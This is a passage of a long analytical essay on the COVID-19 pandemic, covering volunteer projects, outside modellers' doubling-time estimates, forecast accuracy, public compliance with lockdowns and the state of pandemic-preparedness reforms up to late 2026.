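In Works in Progress' *The story of VaccinateCA* (2022), Patrick McKenzie, an American technologist living in Japan, recounts suggesting on Twitter on 14 January that somebody should phone the places that might have vaccine and publish the answers. About 70 people joined overnight, and on the first day their roughly 125 calls found 24 sites with vaccine. At that rate, a person searching alone would need about five calls to find a dose, and possibly more to find one they were eligible for. A volunteer's call could save everyone who read the listing from making the same one. Just over two weeks later there were about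 300 volunteers (KFF Health News' *Tech Companies Mobilize to Schedule Vaccine Appointments, But Often Fall Short*). By April the project covered the whole United States and was supplying data to Google Maps (*Vaccinate The States* (2021)).

McKenzie blames the gap on the way doses were distributed. The federal government sent them to states, which passed them to counties and then to clinics. Other supply chains ran in parallel, with little information shared between them. Whoever answered the phone often could not say where the vaccine was.

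McKenzie says the project helped health workers save many thousands of lives, but there is no independent estimate. The volunteers could only help people use existing doses sooner, and some of those doses would have gone to another patient within days. A public list also favours people who are good at searching the internet. Some officials objected that it undermined their efforts to reserve doses for particular groups, a policy he considered harmful.

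### Three days instead of five

James Annan, the climate scientist who later wrote to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry about SAGE's dates, began with the five-day doubling time that Patrick Vallance gave the public on 16 March 2020. He traced it to that day's report from Imperial College London. The report's assumptions were that each infected person infected 2.4 others and that 6.5 days passed between one infection and the next, which means infections double every 5.1 days. The figures came from early data on Wuhan.

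Annan used a much simpler model, which moves people through four states: susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead. He adjusted the model to match British case reports up to 14 March, rather than using the growth rate from Wuhan, and got a doubling time of three days. Yates got a similar answer without a model. Britain reported 64 new cases on 8 March and 342 on 14 March, which implies doubling about every two and a half days, although more contact tracing could explain part of the rise.

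Annan's *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) explains why the difference mattered so much. Suppose it takes 12 days for an infection to appear in the case reports. If infections double every three days, 100 newly reported cases mean 1,600 new infections a day by now, not counting those that testing misses. If they double every five days, there are about 530. Faster growth also makes an epidemic harder to stop. If each person infects 2.4 others, cutting contacts to 40% of normal is just enough. If each infects 3.2 others, which Annan considers more consistent with a three-day doubling time, contacts must fall to about 30%.

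Annan emailed Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, on 27 March. Ferguson accepted a somewhat higher rate of spread, but the lockdown was already four days old and SAGE had corrected its estimate. Annan first drew his graphs in April. The BBC and a *Guardian* columnist later took up his work, and UnHerd warned readers how simple the model was. His work is evidence of what someone could have calculated in mid-March, not of a timely warning that the government ignored. Hindsight weakens that evidence somewhat, because by April Annan could see which growth rate fitted best.

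One outsider did reach Downing Street in time. In the early hours of 14 March, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, emailed Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician he knew from an education project. Gowers replied the same day that a two-week delay would multiply the harm by "10-ish", according to emails released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. That implies a doubling time of about four days, but his argument didn't depend on the exact figure. He reasoned that if a lockdown would be needed anyway, starting it sooner would mean fewer deaths and probably a shorter lockdown.

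Cummings sent Gowers SAGE's papers and arranged for him to join its meeting on 18 March by phone. Gowers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he did not feel welcome and hardly spoke. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, made most of the points Gowers would have made.

Cummings told MPs that Gowers's calculations had helped persuade the government to change course, but Gowers dismisses the idea, according to the New Statesman. He thinks he mainly reassured Cummings that he was not missing an important counterargument. Gowers is more convincing, since he is turning down credit. Cummings had also told the prime minister on 12 March that the overwhelming danger was being late, in a message released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

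Like the outside analysts, some groups inside SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling subgroup, estimated that the epidemic was growing faster, and a Manchester team presented a doubling time close to three days on 20 March. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, concedes that SPI-M-O and SAGE sometimes lost time by requiring several groups to produce comparable estimates. His team published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die in February, but SPI-M-O did not report one in its consensus statement until March.

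Ferguson now puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. If he is right, the estimates of three and five days were off by about the same amount. Underestimating the speed was more dangerous, however, because a government that overestimated it would probably have locked down too early, which is easier to correct than locking down too late.

### How the forecasts scored

In April 2020 the US CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which accepted forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. Each week the hub combined them into one "ensemble" forecast, which the CDC published.

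*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. The score penalises forecasts that miss or give needlessly wide ranges. The baseline model expected next week's deaths to equal this week's. A score of 0.61 means 39% less error than the baseline. A well-judged 95% range should contain the true number 95% of the time.

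| Forecaster | Error relative to baseline | How often the 95% range contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| University of Massachusetts | 0.63 | 93% |
| Dean Karlen, a particle physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| Steve McConnell, a software consultant | 0.74 | 80% |
| Robert Pagano, unaffiliated | 0.77 | 72% |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) | 0.79 | 59% |
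| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Robert Walraven, unaffiliated | 1.13 | 51% |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 3.17 | 87% |

Affiliation was a poor guide to accuracy. McConnell and Pagano, working outside any university, did slightly better than IHME, a large institute. The London team's average was very poor, probably because of a few enormous misses, since its ranges were usually reasonable. The ensemble gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every state. Even the ensemble tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling.

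Forecasts of cases were much worse than forecasts of deaths. Only 7 of the 22 teams that Lopez and colleagues compared beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the 2020 winter wave, Delta and Omicron, 95% ranges contained the actual number less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow reported cases by a few weeks, but that lag also makes death forecasts less useful to a government deciding when to act.

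Youyang Gu, the best-known independent forecaster, is missing from the table because he stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020. A data scientist working alone, he launched his site in early April, and the CDC was citing it by the end of the month. He used machine learning to fit a standard epidemic model to each region's data, adjusting settings such as the rate of spread before and after lockdown (*Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020)). Annan used a similar approach for Britain. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* compared four major models and found Gu's the best at predicting when deaths would peak, though its forecasts made three to six weeks ahead could still be wrong by about two weeks.

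IHME's first model was more influential and much worse. The White House cited the institute's forecasts. In early April 2020 the model predicted about 60,000 American deaths by August, and the reported toll passed that number before the end of April. The model fitted a curve that fell about as quickly as it rose, but American deaths declined slowly. The table shows a later version built on different principles.

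Forecasting platforms, which pool the guesses of many people, did about as well as the ensembles. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021. For deaths, the crowd's average error was 7% and the Forecast Hub's was 10%. For cases, both were about 33%. There were only six questions of each kind, so the difference on deaths could easily be luck. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a crowd of researchers and volunteers forecasting two weeks ahead had 11% less error than the ensemble on cases but 26% more on deaths.

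These forecasts covered the next few weeks of an epidemic that everyone was already watching, so they are weak evidence about whether crowds can spot a new danger. One reason to doubt that they can is that in February 2020, experienced forecasters put the chance of 200,000 cases at 3%.

### Why some outsiders were heard

The COVID Tracking Project and VaccinateCA supplied information that officials lacked, so nobody had to admit a mistake to use it. Annan and Gowers, by contrast, challenged a number or a policy that official advisers had already defended. The Seattle researchers also contradicted the official account, but they had positive tests, which are harder to dismiss than a model.

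Having a procedure for receiving outside work also mattered. Gowers got a hearing because Cummings happened to know him, which is a poor way to find the best critic. The Forecast Hub accepted forecasts from anyone who used its format and kept them so that others could score them. It could also include a minority view without the majority having to agree. SPI-M-O's members had to agree on a shared estimate, which left out the faster doubling times. A British hub that published every group's estimate in early March would at least have shown ministers that a doubling time of three days was possible.

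These explanations rest on a handful of projects that people remember because they worked. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) found 386 public forecasting models, of which only eight covered the whole world and had published dated forecasts that anyone could check. Most of these researchers worked at IHME, whose own model was among those they assessed. Many of the other models were national or regional, but an official looking for help in April 2020 would still have had no quick way to tell a reliable forecaster like Gu from an unreliable one.

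Outside projects also depended on data from the governments whose gaps they were filling. The COVID Tracking Project could not count a death that a state had never recorded, and almost every forecaster relied on official case reports. When American states began reporting less often, the Johns Hopkins team lost much of its data, and it stopped updating its dashboard in March 2023.

Volunteers and small teams also stop when they are tired or have other work. LNQ, the most accurate team at forecasting cases in the study by Lopez and colleagues, submitted its last forecast in June 2021, just before Delta took off. The Forecast Hub, backed by a university laboratory and a government agency, was still collecting forecasts in the winter of 2024–25. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), researchers at Google had an AI system write forecasting models for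 COVID-19 hospital admissions, and 14 of the models beat the Hub's ensemble over a three-week test. Such systems could take over much of the modelling that Gu did alone, although the test was short and somebody would still need to collect the data.

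## How much were people willing to give up, and for how long?

In early March 2020, British modellers had poor data on infections and almost none on how people would respond to a stay-at-home order. Some doubted that such an order was politically possible.

### A guess about the public

John Edmunds, the epidemiologist on SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the modelling subgroup SPI-M-O had been "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". He had not been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have. Hallett attributes this partly to the government, which had not told the modellers what it was trying to achieve or what it would rule out. The modellers were guessing which measures would be acceptable to ministers, who were themselves unsure what the public would accept and had to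 guess.

The Week reported that until 14 and 15 March, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak, partly because they thought compliance might fade if restrictions came too early and lasted too long. This idea became known as "behavioural fatigue". On 16 March, more than 600 behavioural scientists published an open letter asking the government for its evidence.

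SAGE had a subgroup of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, but the Cabinet Office and Downing Street also had behavioural teams. Hallett found that this sometimes left nobody accountable for advice, and gave the idea of behavioural fatigue as an example. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said its links with SPI-B were "non-existent initially".

David Halpern ran the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that advised the government. *Witness Statement of David Halpern* (2023) says that the health department asked him in February to help the public recognise how serious the virus was without causing panic. In March his team tested seven handwashing posters on 2,600 adults. A similar survey could have asked people whether they would stay at home, though answers to a hypothetical question would have been only a rough guide to what they would do.

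Even if people do tire of restrictions, that was a weak reason to wait. If they will put up with restrictions for 13 weeks, as the advisers assumed, starting a week early uses up one of those weeks, while waiting a week could mean five times as many infections. Waiting makes sense mainly for a government that expects most people to catch the virus anyway and only wants to lower the peak.

People accepted the lockdown when it was ordered. A YouGov poll on 24 March found that 93% of Britons supported it, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the "Stay At Home" campaign effective at maximising compliance. But according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026), the inquiry also found that the slogan gave the impression that health care was closed, and that some people avoided hospital even during heart attacks. Fear of catching the virus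 there also kept people away. In April 2020, emergency departments in England had fewer than half as many visits as a year earlier.

### Fear or the law

Many people changed their habits before any law required it. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured this with phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. It compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but across county or state borders where the rules differed. The Quad Cities, for example, straddle the border between Illinois, which ordered residents to stay at home, and Iowa, which did not. Customers on both sides faced much the same risk and saw the same news, so the difference in visits estimates the order's effect.

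Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses fell by about 60%, and that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that fall. Visits started to drop before the orders, dropped further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered by a similarly modest amount. In a later update for the Becker Friedman Institute, they again found that policy had modest effects, 7.7% in the spring and 8.9% in a later period.

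These figures probably understate the effect of government action. The border comparison misses any effect that reached both sides, such as people in Iowa becoming frightened because Illinois had shut down. It also measures visits to businesses, so it is weak evidence about schools, offices or private parties.

Adam Sheridan and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They compared bank customers' spending in Denmark, which closed much of its economy in March 2020, and Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden. The legal restrictions seem to have mattered most for the young, whose spending fell further in Denmark than in Sweden. Among people over 70, spending fell less in Denmark, perhaps because they had less reason to fear infection there.

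We would expect that age pattern if people mostly protect themselves. Suppose the virus kills one in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds and seven in 1,000 infected people overall, and that each infected person infects one other after five days. Over ten weeks, a 25-year-old's infection leads to 14 others and on average about 0.1 deaths, assuming those people would otherwise have escaped infection. The expected harm to others is roughly a thousand times the expected harm to the 25-year-old. Fear can achieve much of what a lockdown does among people in danger, but it gives everyone else little reason to stay at home.

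### Trading rights for safety

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of what people said they would give up. It added questions to a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, which ran from March 2020 to January 2021, and surveyed another 13,000 people in seven countries in spring 2020. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during a crisis like the pandemic to protect the health of society. The study counted anyone who answered above 5 as willing.

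At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% of people were willing to give up some rights. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan, so willingness did not depend only on the type of government. People were more reluctant to give up privacy than a free press.

Alsan and colleagues first tested whether fear caused this willingness by using weekly changes in local death rates, allowing for how strict the rules were. When deaths rose, people worried more and became more willing to give up rights. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry, a typical difference between respondents, raised the share willing to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points.

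The researchers also ran an experiment in which half the participants outside China saw an explanation of exponential growth, photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and a chart of how distancing could help. This increased their worry, which the researchers used to estimate the effect of fear. By this estimate, the same rise in worry made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their rights. People in the control group would accept phone tracking of infected people only if it saved at least 49 of every 100 lives that would otherwise be lost, and the rise in worry lowered that minimum by about 11 lives.

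People can say yes in a survey without giving anything up, and the questions covered only a temporary crisis. But the answers correlated with real choices in a separate test, such as whether to donate the researchers' money to groups that defend privacy and press freedom.

People's willingness to give up rights also depends on whether they expect to get them back. In a second experiment, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues took a sample of 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those who were told this became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them for good.

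### Did people tire?

In a simple model by Alsan and colleagues, a person gives up a liberty when the risk they perceive exceeds a threshold. Compliance can fall because the danger looks smaller or because the threshold has risen as the sacrifice became harder to bear, and only the second is fatigue. In the weekly survey, willingness to sacrifice rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020. Deaths and worry were also falling, so this drop is not good evidence of fatigue.

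*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) covers behaviour until the end of 2020. It combines 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone location data from 124 countries, and adjusts for how strict the rules were at each point. The table shows changes relative to the first month after each country's first compulsory measure.

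| Behaviour | After 5–6 months | After 7–9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

Distancing declined but did not collapse, and it recovered slightly in the autumn. ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue* reports larger changes in the United States between April and November 2020. The share of people staying at home except for essential activities or exercise fell from 80% to 41%, while the share wearing face coverings rose from 39% to 89%. But many stay-at-home orders had ended by November, so much of the drop in staying at home was people doing what the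 rules now allowed.

The autumn recovery suggests that people were responding to danger, since infections were rising again in many countries. But danger does not fully explain the curve, which kept its shape after Petherick and colleagues adjusted for trends in deaths, internet searches for COVID and the weather. Some fatigue probably set in for demanding behaviour such as avoiding friends, while mask wearing, which takes little effort and can become a habit, kept increasing.

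Early policy rested on two assumptions about compliance, and both were wrong. In a post for Springer Nature Communities, a member of Petherick's team recalls that some governments that were slow to act, including the UK's, had cited doubts that people would follow the rules, while the main epidemic models assumed that compliance would never change. A better model would have let distancing decline slowly and change in response to deaths.

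People in some places put up with far more than 13 weeks. England's three lockdowns lasted about 10, 4 and 12 weeks, with other restrictions in between. Melbourne had six lockdowns that added up to 262 days, and in November 2022 voters in its state re-elected the government that had imposed them, though the election was also about other things. Tolerance had a limit even in China, where protests broke out in several cities in November 2022 after almost three years of strict controls, including a two-month lockdown of Shanghai. The government dropped most of the controls in December, though Omicron had also made them much harder to sustain.

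### Pay, fairness and rule-breakers

Some people who wanted to comply could not afford to. In an Israeli survey in early 2020, 94% said they would isolate at home if the government compensated them for lost wages, but fewer than 57% said they would without compensation. In Britain, statutory sick pay was about £96 a week, and a £500 payment for low-paid workers told to isolate did not arrive until late September. In surveys from March 2020 to January 2021, Louise Smith and colleagues found that only about 43% of people with COVID-19 symptoms in their household said they had isolated fully, and that compliance was lower among people in financial hardship. Britain spent billions finding infected people but got less from it because many of them could not stay at home.

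Poorer people were also less willing to give up rights in the first place. In Alsan and colleagues' data, people in the bottom quarter by income were 14 percentage points less willing than those in the top quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. The income gap remained among people who were equally worried about the virus. This may be because the same rule is harder on someone in a crowded flat who cannot work from home, or because people with little influence rely more on their formal rights. But Petherick and colleagues found that distancing declined at similar rates across social groups. The decline was smaller in countries where people trust one another, which fits the idea that people comply more readily if they expect others to do the same.

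Officials who broke their own rules damaged that expectation. Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, resigned in April 2020 after visiting her second home. On 22 May, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings had driven his family 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown, but he stayed in his job. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were surveying tens of thousands of people, found that confidence in the government then fell sharply in England but not in Scotland or Wales. This is good evidence of an effect on trust, because all three nations were at a similar stage of the epidemic. The effect on behaviour is harder to measure, since the rules were being relaxed at the same time. The parties in Downing Street, for which police issued 126 fines, became public only from late 2021, so they cannot have reduced compliance with the lockdowns, though they may reduce it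 next time.

### Who paid

An opening statement in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) lists worse mental health, damaged education, untreated illness, greater inequality and a 10% fall in GDP in 2020 as consequences of the lockdowns. If British consumers behaved anything like Americans or Swedes, much of the fall in GDP would have happened without a lockdown, so not all of it should be attributed to policy. But policy did cause some of the harm, most clearly through school closures.

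At the peak in April 2020, school closures affected about 1.6 billion pupils and students. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated that children had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children. The Netherlands closed its schools for only eight weeks and has excellent internet access, but pupils there learned little or nothing at home, and losses were up to 60% larger for those whose parents had less education. Uganda kept many pupils out of school for almost two years.

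Losses were also unequal among adults. When Britain locked down, low earners were seven times as likely as high earners to work in a sector that had closed, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic and the response to it together pushed about 70 million more people worldwide into extreme poverty in 2020.

Most of the people who died were over 65, so the young gave up schooling and work largely to protect older people. That can be fair, but someone has to weigh the harm to the young against the protection it gives. NEN's *COVID verdict*, which summarises the inquiry's findings, says that none of the UK's governments examined seriously enough how a lockdown would affect vulnerable people or how closing schools would affect children. The public's willingness to make sacrifices does not show that the sacrifices were justified, especially when many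 of them fell on children, who had no vote.

### Would they do it again?

Public opinion has turned against the restrictions less than the political debate suggests. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 44% of Americans said their area had about the right number of restrictions, 38% said it should have had fewer and 18% said it should have had more. In a 2024 poll by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 56% said closing schools had generally been a good idea, and 70% said the same of requiring masks in shops.

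These questions were about the past, and people's memories of their own fear and precautions shift with their current views. People might also refuse to repeat restrictions they think were right, or stay at home as soon as neighbours start dying even if they resent the earlier restrictions. By September 2021, legislators in at least 26 US states had passed laws that weakened public health powers, which limits the option of imposing restrictions again.

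A new pandemic with visible deaths would probably bring quick voluntary changes again, whatever people now tell pollsters. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from behaviour, much of it driven by fear of infection. The role of fear also makes it weak evidence about threats people cannot see. In the model above, R rises when people nearby get ill. If a danger is distant or abstract, R may stay below c until it is too late to act, even among people who would make large sacrifices once the harm began. Limits on AI development, for example, might have to come before anyone had been visibly harmed.

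Alsan and colleagues' experiment offers some hope, because a few screens of information made people more worried and more willing to accept restrictions. But those people already knew that the virus was real and had seen news coverage of hospitals filling up. Similar information might be less persuasive about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

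## Did the pandemic work as a warning?

COVID-19 was large enough to serve as a warning, but whether it worked depends on what governments have done since. Once the deaths stop, people can no longer see the danger of another pandemic, so governments have to prepare for the next one by remembering the last.

### How warnings fail

Governments can ignore a warning, as British officials in effect did when nobody completed the briefing paper on South Korea's response to MERS. They can also act on a warning but fail to maintain their preparations. In 2006, worried about bird flu, California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and supplies, including 2,400 ventilators. In 2011, short of money, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost less than $6 million a year, and little of the stockpile was left by 2020.

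Preparation can also be too narrow. The philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out in 2015 that people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, but that it did much less to warn people about nuclear weapons. The same thing happens within public health. SARS killed 774 people in 2003, most of them in East Asia, and governments there prepared for another coronavirus. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that officials could authorise new tests in an emergency. It authorised its first commercial coronavirus test on 4 February 2020, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's faulty test, and had tested more than 250,000 people by mid-March. Britain, which SARS had barely affected, kept planning for influenza. In her first report, in 2024, Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

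East Asia's narrow preparation helped because the next threat resembled the last one. Even then, experience did not guarantee a good response. After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but in December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan left the reporting to local officials, who did not want to pass on bad news.

People can also learn opposite lessons from the same event. Those who think lockdowns came too late want governments to have stronger emergency powers, while those who think lockdowns did more harm than good want to take those powers away. Each group can believe it is preparing for the next pandemic while undoing the other's work, so a long list of reforms is weak evidence that a country is better prepared.

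### The record so far

The table shows where the main reforms stood in early December 2026.

| Area | Main steps | Position in December 2026 | Likely effect on preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic agreement | Adopted May 2025 | Not yet open for signature; annex due May 2027 | None yet |
| International Health Regulations | Amended June 2024 | In force since September 2025, but not in the US | Small gain |
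| WHO membership | US gave notice in January 2025 | US left in January 2026 | Loss |
| US preparedness fund | $30 billion proposed in March 2021 | Never passed | None |
| mRNA vaccines | US ended 22 projects in August 2025 | Other funders continue some of the work | Loss |
| US gain-of-function rules | New rules in 2024, replaced in July 2026 | Agencies' guidance due by January 2027 | Unclear |
| UK inquiry | Government has responded to four reports | 11 of 36 recommendations on track, by campaigners' count | Modest gain |

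### A treaty without its main bargain

The WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement. On 20 May 2025 they adopted a text that the WHO describes as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and it will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

The annex would set the terms of the agreement's central exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, tests and drugs they made during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

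Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals, from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts. They differ over where to keep samples and data, on what conditions to share them, and when a company owes something in return. Negotiators also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to bargain with each company later. COVAX's experience supports using complete contracts, because manufacturers have many richer customers once a pandemic has begun.

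In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), a joint appeal from Geneva and Brasília, asked world leaders to help finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September talks reached no consensus, even on how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, the member states again committed to a May 2027 deadline, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

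The exchange itself may be weaker than it looks. In the briefing *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026), a campaigner for access to medicines, argues that withholding a pathogen gives a country little leverage because companies can usually get it elsewhere. COVID-19 supports his argument, since anyone could download the genome from 11 January 2020. Love would instead attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of products, where governments have more power over manufacturers. That would be easier to enforce, but the governments of the most valuable markets, the United States and the European Union, would have to use that power on behalf of other countries. In 2021 they mostly secured doses for their own people first.

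The amended International Health Regulations are a smaller reform, but they are already in force. They add a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alert and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. A higher alert might have made some difference in 2020, but it would not have solved the main problem, which was that most governments did little for a month after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying that they threatened its sovereignty, although they give the WHO no power to order a lockdown.

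Six months later the United States left the WHO altogether. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the official reasons as the organisation's mishandling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states. Most other members concluded from the same events that the WHO needed more secure funding. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their fees by 20%, though they still had to cut the WHO's planned two-year budget by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

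According to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026), the American government has withdrawn its staff from the WHO and is replacing the organization's work with agreements between the United States and individual countries. These could bring better information from countries that want American money. But an outbreak can start anywhere, so the United States would need about 190 agreements to match the WHO's reach. China, where two coronavirus epidemics began, has little reason to offer good terms.

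### Money and vaccines

In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years on pandemic preparedness as part of an infrastructure plan. Congress left the money out of the infrastructure law it passed that November. The House included a smaller sum in a separate spending bill, which the Senate did not pass, and later requests for even more money also failed.

By a rough calculation, the proposal was cheap relative to the losses expected from future pandemics. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year, or 18% over a decade. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the American cost of COVID-19, including the value of lost lives and health, at about $16 trillion. The expected loss over ten years is therefore about $2.9 trillion, and $30 billion would pay for itself if it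 reduced that loss by just over 1%. The spending would be worthwhile even if the $16 trillion estimate were several times too high. The difficulty is political, since voters rarely reward a government for preventing a pandemic.

International funding for preparedness has also fallen short. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which opened that November to provide it, started with pledges of $1.4 billion in total.

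The United States has also cut back on mRNA vaccines, the technology that worked best. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, and his department put $500 million into a vaccine platform based on killed whole viruses.

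Kennedy is partly right, because mRNA vaccines did not prevent most infections with later variants, although they still protected well against severe illness. Returning to whole-virus vaccines would also cause less delay at the start than people might expect. China's Sinopharm began testing one in people in April 2020, about a month after Moderna. But the Chinese whole-virus vaccines were 51% and 79% effective in trials reviewed by the WHO, compared with about 95% for the mRNA vaccines, and producing them requires growing large quantities of the live virus. Funding both technologies would be safer, for the same reason that Operation Warp Speed bought several types of vaccine.

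Other countries can replace only part of the American money. Moderna opened a factory in England in September 2025 that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. In December CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, offered up to $54.3 million to continue the bird flu trial.

### Rules for risky research

Because the origin of the virus is unsettled, a sensible government would reduce the risk of both laboratory accidents and infections from wildlife. China banned the trade in wild animals for food in February 2020, while American policy has focused on laboratories.

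Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traces the May 2024 rules on such studies partly to concern about American-funded research in Wuhan. Critics such as the AI researcher Nate Soares had already taken the lack of a ban as a bad sign for AI policy. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the rules took effect. He gave officials 120 days to produce it, but they took more than 14 months.

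The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers experiments that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible, changing which species it can infect or helping it to resist vaccines. A single national board will review borderline projects, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

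Many ordinary experiments could produce one of the seven outcomes, so what the rules cover depends almost entirely on how officials interpret the second condition. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, gave the 2025 order only cautious support, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the new policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology fears the rules will be too restrictive. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its strategy chief says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

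Even a tiny chance of an accident can justify strict rules. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on influenza in one laboratory had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the pandemic were as deadly as COVID-19, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths per laboratory per year, and few experiments could justify that. Researchers who do this work replied that the true risk was far lower. At 1 in 100 million, the expected toll would be 0.2 deaths a year, and a ban would be hard to defend.

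The policy also has large gaps. It exempts most purely computational work and does not prohibit privately funded research, which would take further legislation to ban. Federally funded projects that might count as dangerous have been on hold since May 2025 and will stay on hold until agencies issue their guidance and the review system is working. The last deadline is 16 January 2027, so some harmless studies may be delayed by 20 months.

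### Britain's recommendations

The UK has examined its own failures more thoroughly than almost any other country, but slowly. Sweden's commission finished in 2022, whereas the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report only in July 2024. Its sixth, the *Care Sector (Module 6) Report*, appeared in October 2026, and others will follow until 2027.

In March, the UK government (2026) responded to the second report, which covered political decisions and made 19 recommendations. One was to recruit SAGE's experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025). Open recruitment might have brought in people like James Annan, but it would not by itself have let a minority's estimate of the doubling time reach ministers.

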